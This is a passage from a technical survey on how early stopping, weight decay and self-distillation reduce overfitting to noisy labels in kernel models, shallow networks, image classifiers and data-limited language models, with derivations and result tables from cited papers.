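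They suspected label errors, since some ImageNet images have the wrong label and others show several objects but have only one label. To see how such errors could matter, they analysed a linear classifier on two normal clusters, with the number of weights a fixed multiple of the number of examples. If the labels are clean, the error of the exact fit goes to zero as the sample grows. If a fixed share of the labels is flipped, the error of the exact fit stays above a positive constant, while the error of a suitably stopped classifier still goes to zero. The constant gets smaller as the number of weights per example increases.

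The results of two experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed with this analysis. When Wen and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random, validation accuracy rose and then fell sharply during training. With 20% of the labels flipped, making a 16-layer residual network wider raised its final accuracy but hardly changed its best accuracy during training, so early stopping helped less.

In a third experiment, they continued training a 101-layer network on ImageNet but excluded images whose label was not among the network's five most likely classes. Validation accuracy then kept rising, whereas it fell if they kept all the images. This suggests that label errors caused the drop, although the rule probably also excludes difficult images with correct labels.

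The number of weights cannot explain all of these differences. The residual networks of Wen and colleagues had around ten million weights, or roughly 200 per CIFAR-10 image. That is more than in the largest networks of the main cats-and-dogs experiment, yet the residual networks' accuracy fell once labels were flipped. The two studies also differ in the number of classes, the share of wrong labels and the size of the training set, and neither shows which of these matters.

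Two 2021 papers, one by Nakkiran and colleagues and the other by Heckel and Yilmaz, described epoch-wise double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and falls again within a single run. Early stopping therefore looks more valuable when compared with a run that ends near the peak than with one that continues through the second descent.

The cats-and-dogs experiments therefore show that a deep network can fit many random labels with little or no harm to its predictions, but not that large networks in general can do without early stopping. All of this evidence comes from image classification, and the experiments in which early stopping made little difference used fewer than 10,000 training images.

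### Rules and facts

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a solvable problem to find out when an exact fit can be the best fit. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) had introduced this problem to study models that must learn rules and remember exceptions. For example, a language model should learn that English verbs form the past tense with "-ed" and also remember that "go" becomes "went".

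The inputs are random vectors x in d dimensions. A hidden weight vector w*, drawn with no preferred direction, gives each input a score, w*·x/√d. With probability 1 − ε, the label is the sign of the score (a rule). With probability ε, it is +1 or −1 at random (a fact). For the learner, this is the same as flipping each label with probability ε/2, but the evaluation also counts how many facts the model reproduces.

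The learner is a kernel model whose similarity between two inputs is a smooth function k of u = x·x'/d. In high dimensions, two different random inputs are almost perpendicular, so u is close to 0 and k(u) is close to the straight line k(0) + k′(0)·u. For an input compared with itself, u = 1, and the kernel exceeds that line by

k(1) − k(0) − k′(0).

The learner therefore behaves like a linear model in which each training example also has a private feature that no other input shares. The linear part learns the rule, and the private features let the model fit any label that the rule gets wrong. (The constant k(0) has no effect on the errors in the limit of large n and d.)

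The kernel angle ω measures the balance between the two parts:

tan²ω = k′(0) / (k(1) − k(0) − k′(0)).

A large angle means a strong linear part and weak private features. At a small angle, the private features dominate.

### The critical angle

Private features work like the many weak random inputs that can replace an explicit ridge penalty. New inputs do not have these features, so only the linear part affects the test error. When the kernel model fits every label exactly, its linear part equals a ridge fit with penalty

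cot²ω·(d/n).

The best penalty for the linear part follows from the formula for an isotropic signal, λ* = σ²·(p/n)/L², with p = d. A label's correlation with its score is

c = (1 − ε)·√(2/π),

where √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is the average absolute value of a standard normal score. The labels have variance 1. A linear function of the score therefore explains c² of it, and the remaining 1 − c² acts as noise. This gives

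λ* = (1/c² − 1)·(d/n).

The built-in penalty equals the best one when cot²ω = 1/c² − 1, which simplifies to

sin ω = (1 − ε)·√(2/π).

This critical angle is about 53 degrees without random labels, 40 degrees at ε = 0.2 and 24 degrees at ε = 0.5. More noise requires a larger penalty, and therefore stronger private features. The number of examples does not affect the critical angle, because both penalties are proportional to d/n.

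During training, the linear part has the same filter as gradient flow on a loss with a ridge penalty. For squared error, stopping early helps on average only if that penalty is below λ*. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that the same boundary holds for classification error, for any ratio of examples to dimensions and any finite random start. There are three cases:

- Above the critical angle, the built-in penalty is too small. The test error reaches its minimum at a finite time and later rises, so stopping early helps.
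- Below the critical angle, the built-in penalty is too large. The test error falls until the model fits every label, but the final fit shrinks the rule too much.
- At the critical angle, the test error also falls throughout, and the exact fit has the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any training time.

The third result holds because the linear part of the exact fit is then the best ridge fit. The test error depends only on the angle between the fitted and true weight vectors. The filter with the lowest squared error also gives the smallest angle, since otherwise rescaling a better-aligned fit would give a lower squared error.

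A stopped fit could only match this if its filter were proportional to s/(s + λ*). Writing q for the built-in penalty, that would require

(s + λ*)·(1 − exp(−t(s + q))) = constant·(s + q)

at every eigenvalue s. The right side is a straight line in s and the left side is curved, so they cannot agree over a whole range of eigenvalues.

### How much stopping gains in this model

At an angle of π/5 (36 degrees), the boundary is at ε ≈ 0.263. With fewer random labels than this, training to an exact fit is best for this kernel, and with more, stopping early is better. The table shows test errors calculated from the model's formulas for this kernel, with five examples per input dimension. The last column gives the lowest error that any kernel in the family can reach at any training time.

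| Random labels ε | Built-in penalty | Best penalty λ* | Error of exact fit | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| 0.263 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.06 | 26.4% | 26.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 7.65 | 39.5% | 39.1% |

Even with 80% random labels, early stopping can lower the error by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's map of the stopping benefit for this kernel likewise has contours from 0.1 to 0.4 points. Fitting random labels does little harm because the private features absorb much of the noise.

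Above the critical angle, the built-in ridge penalty is too small, and an explicit penalty can make up the difference exactly. At ε = 0.5 in the table, the difference is 1.06 − 0.38 = 0.68. With this penalty, ridge reaches the lowest possible error and early stopping does slightly worse, as in linear regression with an isotropic signal. Below the critical angle, the built-in penalty already shrinks too much, and a positive explicit penalty only increases the excess.

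However, tuned ridge no longer fits the training labels exactly, and a positive penalty can prevent the model from reproducing some facts. Farné and colleagues therefore distinguish the many kernels that can reach the lowest test error with a suitable penalty from the far fewer that can do so while reproducing every fact. If the apparently random labels are real exceptions, such as irregular verbs, this difference is a reason to prefer the critical kernel.

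Simulations with Gaussian kernels matched the predicted curves. In one of them, the model started from large random coefficients and memorised the facts before its test error had finished falling, but much later the test error rose slightly. A network that reaches its best test error after memorising every random label may therefore still have a finite best stopping time.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained Gaussian kernels of different widths on 3,072 images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles. The test error rose towards the end of training for some widths but barely rose for others. The kernels that gained little from early stopping were not always the most accurate, as the model predicts for angles below the critical one.

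The boundary depends on the rule having no preferred direction. It stays the same when the inputs have unequal variances, as long as the rule's direction is unrelated to those variances, but it can move if the rule lies mainly in the directions of highest variance. The kernel is also fixed, so the model shows that an exact fit can be optimal but not how a deep network would learn features that make it optimal.

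### When fitting noise undoes feature learning

Theories that do follow feature learning have reached the opposite conclusion for shallow networks. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study a network with m hidden units whose output is the average of

(output weight) × (activation of the hidden unit).

The inputs are random vectors in d dimensions. The label depends on the input only through its component along one hidden direction, plus random noise. To predict well, the hidden units have to align with that direction. Montanari and Urbani follow gradient flow with squared loss in the limit of large n, d and m, keeping n/(md) fixed, so the number of examples per weight stays the same as the network grows. If the output weights start at a moderate size, training has three phases:

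| Training time | What the network learns | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Hidden units align with the hidden direction | Falls together with the training error |
| Between 1 and m | Output weights grow and the training error falls slowly | Stays roughly constant |
| Order m and longer | The network fits the noise and loses its alignment | Rises to that of a fixed-kernel method |

The delay is long because the output weights must first grow large. A bound Bartlett proved in 1996 implies that the network can fit pure noise only if its average output weight is at least of order √m times the noise's standard deviation. The weights start at a size that does not depend on m, and gradient flow takes time of order m to make them that large. As they grow, the alignment of the hidden units shrinks to order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this loss of alignment "feature unlearning".

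In this theory, the best time to stop is at the end of the first phase, but a long period follows in which further training does little harm. If the training set grows in proportion to the network's width, this period is longer in wider networks, so they start to overfit later.

The result also depends on the initial weights. If the output weights start at order √m, the network skips some or all of the feature learning, and its test error is worse from the beginning.

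Most of this analysis uses a method from statistical physics and replaces the network's errors with normally distributed random functions that have the same mean and covariance. Simulations of real two-layer networks agreed well with the analysis. Montanari and Urbani also prove, without this approximation, that the gap between training and test error stays small for times much shorter than m^(1/4). The proof confirms that overfitting is delayed in wide networks, but not that it takes a time of order m.

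### A network that memorises patches of noise

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang et al., 2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network for classification. Each input has two patches. One is a fixed signal vector μ multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1), and the other is random noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Each training label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half.

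All n examples contain the same signal, but each has its own noise patch. The network therefore learns the signal faster than it memorises a single noise patch by a factor of about

n·‖μ‖²/(σ²d).

Han and colleagues assume that this factor stays bounded as the problem grows, so that both processes matter, and that d is larger than about n². Under these assumptions, they prove that training has two stages.

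In the first stage of training, the signal dominates. After on the order of nm/(ησ²d) steps, where m is the number of hidden units and η the step size, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Stopping at this point gives a test error of at most exp(−d/(Cn)) for some constant C. The training loss is then at most ln 2 for each correctly labelled example and at least ln 2 for each mislabelled one, so it separates the two groups perfectly.

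In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero, which requires the network to memorise the noise patches of mislabelled examples. For a constant share of these examples, the memorised noise eventually outweighs the signal. The test error is then at least half the probability that a label is flipped, or half the smaller probability if the two classes have different ones.

This lower bound relies on unusual test data, in which each input contains a noise patch from a random training example plus some fresh noise. Han and colleagues chose this to imitate irrelevant features, such as backgrounds, that recur in training and test images. If the patch comes from a mislabelled example that the network has memorised, it pulls the prediction towards the wrong class. The theorem does not cover test inputs with entirely new noise patches, where the harm might be much smaller because, in so many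 dimensions, a new patch is almost perpendicular to all the memorised ones.

In an experiment with 100 artificial examples and 10% flipped labels, the network's accuracy on the mislabelled examples fell to zero and later rose, as the theory predicts. A deeper network trained on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and automobiles, with 20% of the labels flipped, followed the same order. Its test accuracy was always lower than that of a network trained on clean labels. This comparison measures how much the noisy labels reduced accuracy, but doesn't measure whether stopping early improved it.

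Both theories agree with the results for the two-layer networks in the cats-and-dogs experiment, which got worse as they memorised the random labels. The results for the larger, deeper networks are harder to explain. Slow overfitting in wide networks would explain their stable test error if they had not yet fitted the noise, but they already predicted every random label correctly. In Montanari and Urbani's theory, networks lose the learned features in the same phase in which they fit the noise.

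In experiments on CIFAR-10, Farné and colleagues also found that the features learned by deeper networks greatly reduce the conflict between remembering facts and predicting well, while fixed kernels do not. This may be because deep networks learn features balanced like those of the critical kernel, which capture the shared rule strongly enough to predict well and keep enough detail about individual examples to store the exceptions. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open whether this happens and which aspects of depth, size or training would cause it.

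## Why weight decay in deep networks is not ridge shrinkage

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. With step size η and training loss f, a gradient descent step becomes

w_new = (1 − ηλ)·w − η·∇f(w),

which is exactly a step on f plus the penalty ½λ‖w‖². In a linear model with half the average squared error as the loss, training with decay therefore converges to the ridge fit. Decay itself treats all directions alike. Weak directions shrink more only because the loss pulls them back less.

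Tuned weight decay removed most of the double-descent peak in Nakkiran and colleagues' convolutional networks, as one might expect if it reduced variance the way ridge does. But weight decay is equivalent to ridge only under plain gradient descent, and only when shrinking the weights changes the predictions. Many deep networks violate at least one of these conditions.

### Layers whose scale does not matter

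Many image networks use batch normalisation, which takes a unit's input, subtracts its mean over the current batch of examples and divides the result by its standard deviation. Doubling the unit's weights doubles the input, the mean and the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that a penalty on the weights' squared length therefore cannot make the function simpler, since training can shrink the weights without changing any prediction.

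Decay still affects training. If f(αw) = f(w) for every α > 0, the gradient at αw is the gradient at w divided by α, and it is always perpendicular to w. Write w = ρu, where ρ is the length and u the direction, and let G be the length of the gradient at u. One step gives

w_new = ρ·[(1 − ηλ)·u − (η/ρ²)·∇f(u)].

The direction, which alone determines the predictions, therefore moves with an effective step size of about η/ρ². By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length becomes

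(1 − ηλ)²·ρ² + η²G²/ρ².

Gradient steps lengthen the weight vector, and weight decay shortens it. If G stays constant and ηλ is small, the weight norm ρ settles where ρ⁴ = ηG²/(2λ), and each step then turns the weight vector by about √(2ηλ) radians. (van Laarhoven's summary table has η/λ where the derivation gives ηλ.) With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians per step. Without decay, the weights keep growing, and the angle per step after k steps is about 1/√(2k), which is 0.01 after 5,000 steps and 0.001 after 500,000. A larger λ therefore makes the effective steps larger.

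In van Laarhoven's experiments on CIFAR-10, settings with the same effective step size had similar test errors. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, λ hardly mattered unless it was very large.

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that weight decay raised the test accuracy of a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. Almost all of the gain came from applying decay to the layers with batch normalisation, where it cannot restrict the function. Applying it to the last layer, where it can restrict the function, made little difference. They then trained a network without decay but rescaled each layer's weights after every epoch to the norm they had in the run with decay. This closed almost the whole accuracy gap. They attribute this to larger effective steps, which strengthen the gradient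 noise from small batches and so favour solutions that predict better.

### A limit on each weight

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the loss includes a penalty on the squared length of the weights, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large loss gradients shrink less. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, avoids this by applying weight decay separately, without rescaling it.

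The resulting method no longer minimises the loss plus a squared-length penalty. A simplified version of AdamW uses only the sign of each gradient:

w_new = (1 − ηλ)·w − η·sign(∇f(w)).

If training settles at some w, each weight with a nonzero gradient satisfies λw = −sign(∇f), so its size is exactly 1/λ. Weights with zero gradient have a size of at most 1/λ. These are the first-order conditions for minimising f with every weight constrained to lie between −1/λ and 1/λ.

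Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that AdamW itself can only converge to points that satisfy these conditions. If the loss is convex, the limit is the best fit within the bounds. The theorem requires gradients computed on the full training set, step sizes that never increase and have an infinite sum, and a running average of squared gradients with at least as long a memory as the running average of gradients. Xie and Li show by counterexample that the result can fail without the last requirement. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training converges.

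Limiting each weight, as AdamW does, reduces variance differently from ridge. Take a model with a single weight, a least-squares value of 2 and s = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, ridge halves the weight to 1, but AdamW leaves it at 2 because its limit is 10. With λ = 1, ridge reduces the weight to 0.18, and AdamW reduces it to its new limit of 1. The AdamW limit doesn't depend on s, so it gives no extra protection where the inputs vary little. An overparameterised model may also have many exact fits within the limits, in which case decay doesn't prevent interpolation.

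### What decay does during ordinary training

Most training runs use small batches and stop before the weights converge. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) studies weight decay under these conditions, first in image networks trained for many passes over the data.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks with different initial step sizes. The networks reached the same training loss and the same weight length, and therefore the same penalised loss, so the penalised loss cannot explain why their test errors differed. A network that fits every label can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by making its weights longer. D'Angelo and colleagues propose that decay stops this growth and keeps the loss above zero, so the gradients of individual batches continue to differ. They conjecture that this noise acts like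 a penalty on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, though this remains unproven. In their experiments, a larger ηλ did lower this sensitivity, and test error on Tiny ImageNet was lowest at ηλ ≈ 0.005.

They also trained a 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 on text it saw about once. Training and test loss were almost equal even without decay, so there was hardly any overfitting to reduce. Decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss. A run without decay reproduced the whole loss curve of the run with decay when they adjusted its step size to match the other run's η/‖w‖. This worked in 32-bit arithmetic, but in the commonly used 16-bit format the run without decay diverged, so decay also helps keep training stable.

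### Weights that multiply each other

In a deep network, the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, which changes the effect of a squared-length penalty. Suppose a linear model's coefficient is a product b = u·v. For a given b, the smallest value of u² + v² is 2|b|, reached when |u| = |v|. Penalising ½λ(u² + v²) is therefore the same as penalising λ|b|, the lasso penalty.

The best coefficient in one direction is then the least-squares value moved towards zero by λ/s, stopping at zero. With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.04, a least-squares value of 0.5 becomes 0.1, and a value of 0.3 becomes 0. Ridge would multiply both by 0.71. The factor by which the lasso shrinks a coefficient depends on the labels, so the lasso isn't a spectral filter. For two weight matrices, the corresponding penalty on their product is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the product's singular values. These are the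 factors by which a matrix stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions.

Products also change the fit when the loss contains no penalty. A diagonal linear network is a linear model with coefficients

b = u₊v₊ − u₋v₋.

It can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but gradient descent on the factors finds a different exact fit. Azulay and colleagues showed in 2021 that, if gradient flow reaches zero training error, it finds the exact fit that minimises the sum over coefficients of

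q(b) = ½·∫₀ᵇ arcsinh(2z/√k) dz,

where k sets the size of the starting weights. For coefficients much smaller than √k, q is close to b²/(2√k), a ridge penalty. For much larger ones, it grows only slightly faster than |b|. At k = 0.01, doubling a coefficient from 1 to 2 multiplies the penalty by about 2.5, compared with 4 for a squared penalty and 2 for the lasso.

Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, stopped training such networks before they fitted the data exactly. After matching the strength of the penalty q to the stopping time, they found that the stopped networks performed almost the same as regression with that penalty. So early stopping again resembles a penalised fit, but the penalty is q rather than squared length. The evidence is numerical, and Kur and colleagues leave a proof to future work.

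The change of penalty affects whether early stopping helps. With ridge, an exact fit to noisy labels is never best when the inputs have equal variance. Kur and colleagues prove that with penalties based on Σ|b|^r, where r is strictly between 1 and 2, an exact fit predicts better than a nearly exact one, even with noisy labels, if there are many more inputs than examples and few enough coefficients are non-zero. With r = 1 and noisy labels, the exact fit is again worse. In diagonal networks with 2,000 examples, 10,000 inputs and 2% non-zero coefficients, the last part of training likewise reduced the test error more when k was smaller.

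The optimiser can also change how weight decay penalises a product of weight matrices. K-FAC, for example, rescales gradients using an estimate of the loss's curvature. Zhang and colleagues show that when one version of K-FAC trains a linear network, decay on the separate layers penalises the squared size of the derivative of the whole network's output with respect to its input. This penalty is much closer to ridge because it shrinks the function itself.

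### Measuring the penalty in a trained network

When theory gives no formula for the penalty, one can try to estimate it with the gradient-cancelling method of Rudoler and colleagues. They tested the method on early stopping in linear regression with ten inputs, where a general quadratic penalty has 55 unknown coefficients but one trained model gives only ten equations. They therefore trained ten models on different datasets, stopped each at step 500, and recovered the full penalty matrix that Ali and colleagues' formula predicts.

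In a single model, a separate penalty was fitted for each of the ten weights. These penalties didn't match the theoretical matrix, but retraining with them reproduced the early-stopped weights. That is a weak test, because ten free penalties can exactly cancel ten gradient components whenever no weight is zero. A single ridge penalty shared by all the weights fell towards zero as training continued, as the theory predicts.

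They then applied the method to dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step. In linear models, dropout acts like a ridge penalty whose strength depends on the data. For digit classifiers of various widths and depths, the best single ridge number accounted for only a small share of the squared loss gradient. The estimated number rose at high dropout rates in narrow networks, but was often flat or falling in wider ones. Retraining with the estimated penalty instead of dropout did not recover the original test performance. A ridge number may therefore describe part of dropout's effect, but it cannot replace dropout.

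### Decay under label noise

If weight decay worked like ridge regression, tuning it should help a lot when many labels are wrong. In *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov trained two networks on 3,000 handwritten digits and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on four text classification tasks. For BERT, they penalised the change from the pretrained weights instead of the weights themselves. The table shows test accuracy at the end of training with 60% of the labels replaced at random.

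| Model and data | No penalty | Squared length | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 45.7% | 45.8% | 63.6% |
| Recurrent network, digits | 51.7% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| BERT, news topics | 44.1% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
| BERT, encyclopedia topics | 73.7% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| BERT, question topics | 41.0% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| BERT, review ratings | 29.8% | 38.6% | 42.8% |

Ordinary weight decay made almost no difference on the digits, although Andriianov and colleagues had tuned its strength on clean validation data for each noise level. Scale invariance can't explain this, because the fully connected network has no normalisation layers.

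The nuclear-norm version of weight decay subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value of a weight matrix, whereas ordinary decay multiplies them all by the same factor. Subtracting 0.001 removes 10% of a singular value of 0.01 but only 0.1% of a singular value of 1. The weights then concentrate on fewer directions, which seems to leave less room for memorising individual labels. The comparison doesn't include early stopping, so the nuclear norm may have no advantage over a well-chosen stopping time.

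The BERT results are much closer to ridge shrinkage. In the kernel regime, a squared penalty on the distance from the starting weights is exactly ridge regression, and on BERT this penalty raised accuracy by 9 to 34 percentage points. The experiment did not include ordinary decay towards zero on BERT, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on pulling the weights towards their starting values rather than towards zero.

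### Decay when language models reuse their data

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The preceding text rarely determines that token completely, so the labels are noisy, and a model that sees the same text many times can memorise the unpredictable part. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights had a higher test loss than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the step size and the number of epochs. When they also tuned weight decay, test loss fell steadily as model size increased, as it does in optimally tuned ridge regression.

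| Weights | Best decay λ | Best step size η | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |

The best weight decay λ rises with the number of weights per token, as the best ridge penalty does. But the best step size η falls, so the product ηλ, which controls the effective step size in scale-invariant layers, shows no clear trend.

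Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found the trade-off between bias and variance that one would expect from shrinkage. They trained models with up to a billion weights for 1 to 16 epochs and modelled the cost of overfitting as

P × (number of repeats) × (weights / unique tokens).

Raising decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, but increased the loss when the models saw each token only once. Strong decay therefore helps only when tokens are repeated enough. With 250 million unique tokens, the two settings performed about equally well at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. With about three times as much computation, and with model size and number of epochs chosen for each setting using the fitted law, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 20.3 with strong decay and 23.1 with standard decay.

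Other work on repeated text supports this conclusion. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best weight decay rose with the number of epochs and reached 1.6 for a model with 30 million weights. The training recipe in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) includes decay on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, though it also changes other settings.

Weight decay clearly reduces overfitting on repeated text, so D'Angelo and colleagues' claim that it is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" is too strong in that setting. It is less certain that decay does this by shrinking the learned function. Lovelace and colleagues kept the step size schedule fixed when they raised λ, so the effective step size probably rose too. Repeating the step-size matching experiment on reused text would help separate the two explanations.

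## What self-distillation does in deep networks

In linear regression, self-distillation reduces variance by shrinking the teacher's fit a second time, most strongly in the directions where the inputs vary least. It also improves the accuracy of image classifiers, sometimes by ten percentage points when half the labels are wrong. But it can also improve fully trained networks when the labels are clean, which noise reduction does not explain.

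### Gains that grow with the label noise

Das and Sanghavi tested self-distillation on five image datasets with 100 to 257 classes. They used linear probing, which trains only the last layer of a pretrained network, on networks pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced some labels with a random class, with a similar class, or with one of the five classes that a teacher trained on clean labels was worst at distinguishing from the true one. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy a purely distilled student gained over its teacher.

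| Dataset and type of error | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, random | −0.04 | 2.51 | 6.14 | 8.54 |
| CIFAR-100, random | −0.23 | 0.63 | 1.34 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | −0.23 | 1.19 | 2.80 | 4.19 |
| Food-101, confusable classes | −0.37 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Distillation did not improve accuracy on clean labels, but its benefit rose steadily with the label noise. As in linear regression, the best mixing weight ξ was above 1 when many labels were wrong. With half the Caltech-256 labels replaced at random, accuracy was 57.6% for the teacher, 66.2% for the purely distilled student, and 67.7% for a student with ξ = 1.5. With features from a different network, the best weight was 3.5, which gained 5.9 points, compared with 2.0 for pure distillation. On Flowers-102 with 30% wrong labels, the best weight was 5.

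In the main experiments, Das and Sanghavi used one common value of weight decay without tuning it. When they cut it to a fifth of that value on Caltech-256, the largest gain from distillation rose from 10.0 to 13.1 points, so distillation probably made up for a penalty that was too weak. They did not compare distillation with a tuned penalty or with early stopping, either of which might have removed as much noise.

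### How a student outvotes a wrong label

Das and Sanghavi also prove when a student beats its teacher in logistic regression. Suppose there are two equally large classes. Any two examples have similarity c if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise, and a share ρ of the labels in each class is flipped. The teacher has N training examples and a ridge penalty λ. If N is large and we replace the logistic curve by its tangent at zero, the teacher's prediction for a training example is

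w·(its own label) + (1 − w)·(average label of its class), with w = (1 − c)/(1 − c + 4Nλ).

The weight w is the ridge filter for the differences between examples of the same class. A purely distilled student averages the teacher's predictions in the same way, so w² takes the place of w. A mislabelled example gets the right class when the predicted probability of that class exceeds one half:

- teacher: (1 − w)·(1 − ρ) > ½
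- student: (1 − w²)·(1 − ρ) > ½

With w = 2/7, the teacher corrects the wrong labels as long as fewer than about 30% are flipped, and the student does so up to about 46%. Das and Sanghavi bound the error of the tangent approximation, which narrows the range where only the student succeeds. For this w, they prove that when between 38% and 44% of labels are flipped, the student classifies every example correctly while the teacher gets every mislabelled one wrong. The trade-off is that the student is less confident in the correct labels.

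Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, extend the analysis to many classes and repeated rounds. They allow some similarity between classes and again use a linear approximation. After k fits, counting the teacher's, the prediction for a training example is

wᵏ·(its own label) + (uᵏ − wᵏ)·(average label of its class) + (1 − uᵏ)·(equal probability for every class).

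Here u is the ridge filter for the differences between classes. It is larger than w because many examples share those differences. Let A be the share of a class with the correct label and B the share with some particular wrong label. For an example with that wrong label, the true class comes out on top if

(uᵏ − wᵏ)·A > wᵏ + (uᵏ − wᵏ)·B, or equivalently A − B > 1/((u/w)ᵏ − 1).

Each round lowers the right side. In one of Jeong and Chung's examples, with ten classes, w is about 0.49 and u about 0.66. The right side is then 2.9 for the teacher and 1.2 for the first student. Since A − B cannot exceed 1, both repeat the wrong labels. The right side falls to 0.70 after three fits and 0.30 after five. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, three fits can correct the wrong labels when up to 27% of labels are wrong, and five fits when up to 63% are. Further rounds eventually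 do harm, because uᵏ also shrinks. After ten fits uᵏ is below 0.02, so all ten classes have almost the same probability and small chance differences can determine the predicted class.

Both papers present these results as accuracy on the whole population, but the formulas describe training examples, where each example's own label affects its prediction. A new input has no such label, and if it is equally similar to every training example of its class, the teacher already classifies it by the average label of its class. The teacher is then right whenever the true label is the most common one in that class. Real inputs resemble some training examples more than others, and the most similar ones may be mislabelled. Averaging over the class can then help, but neither theorem shows by how much.

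Jeong and Chung measured test accuracy on CIFAR-100, again with linear probing, at very high noise levels:

| Wrong labels | Teacher | One round | Three rounds | Student of the teacher's top two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51.2% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| 80% | 42.7% | 44.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| 85% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 42.2% |

The first round brought most of the gain from repeated distillation. The last column shows a variant in which the student's label gives probability ½ to each of the teacher's two most likely classes. For a mislabelled example, theory predicts that these are the given label and the true class. The example's own label then weights both equally, and the class average favours the true class. In theory, this works whenever A exceeds B, however large w is.

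### Soft labels and flat minima

Linear probing can't show what happens when a network also learns its features. In *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025) trained whole networks on the original labels of several datasets. They compared two forms of self-distillation within a single training run. One mixes each label with the network's prediction from the previous epoch. The other, their own method, gradually replaces the label with a running average of the network's predictions.

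| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Previous epoch's predictions | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.9% | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 64.4% | 64.0% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

An older explanation comes from Zhang and Sabuncu, who in 2020 interpreted self-distillation as label smoothing tailored to each example. A teacher might give a photograph of a dog some probability of being a cat but almost none of being a teapot. Ordinary label smoothing takes a little probability away from the given class and spreads it evenly over all classes, which discourages overconfident predictions. In the table, it gained 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and lost 0.4 on Tiny ImageNet, while both forms of self-distillation gained more than a point on each. Softer labels alone therefore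 explain only a small part of the gain, and the details of the teacher's predictions seem to matter.

Tailoring the soft labels to each example matters even more when the given label is wrong. Uniform label smoothing still gives the wrong class the highest probability, but a teacher can move most of the probability to the true class.

In 2022, Pham and colleagues proposed that students predict better because they end in flatter minima, which are weights where small changes hardly raise the training loss. This is difficult to test because flatness depends on the scale of the weights. In a layer with batch normalisation, doubling the weights divides the second derivatives of the loss by four without changing any prediction. Students can also remove noise without reaching a flatter minimum. In the linear-probing experiments, some students gained ten points even though the penalised loss has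 only one minimum. Flatter minima might still explain gains on clean labels in fully trained networks, but testing this would require changing the flatness while keeping the labels the same.

### Combining what two networks learn

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed the multi-view account. Suppose either the wheels or the headlights are enough to recognise most cars, but some photographs show only one of them. A single network tends to learn one of these features and ignore the other. Networks trained from different random starts learn different ones, so averaging their predictions helps. A student has to learn its teacher's feature to match the teacher's predictions, and may also learn another because of its own random start. Self-distillation would then help in the same way as averaging two networks, even if all the labels were correct.

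Kim and colleagues' data-limited language models allow a rough test. The teacher, a model with 300 million weights, had a test loss of 3.71. The researchers then trained a fresh student of the same size on a mixture of the original text and new text sampled from the teacher, and its loss was 3.44.

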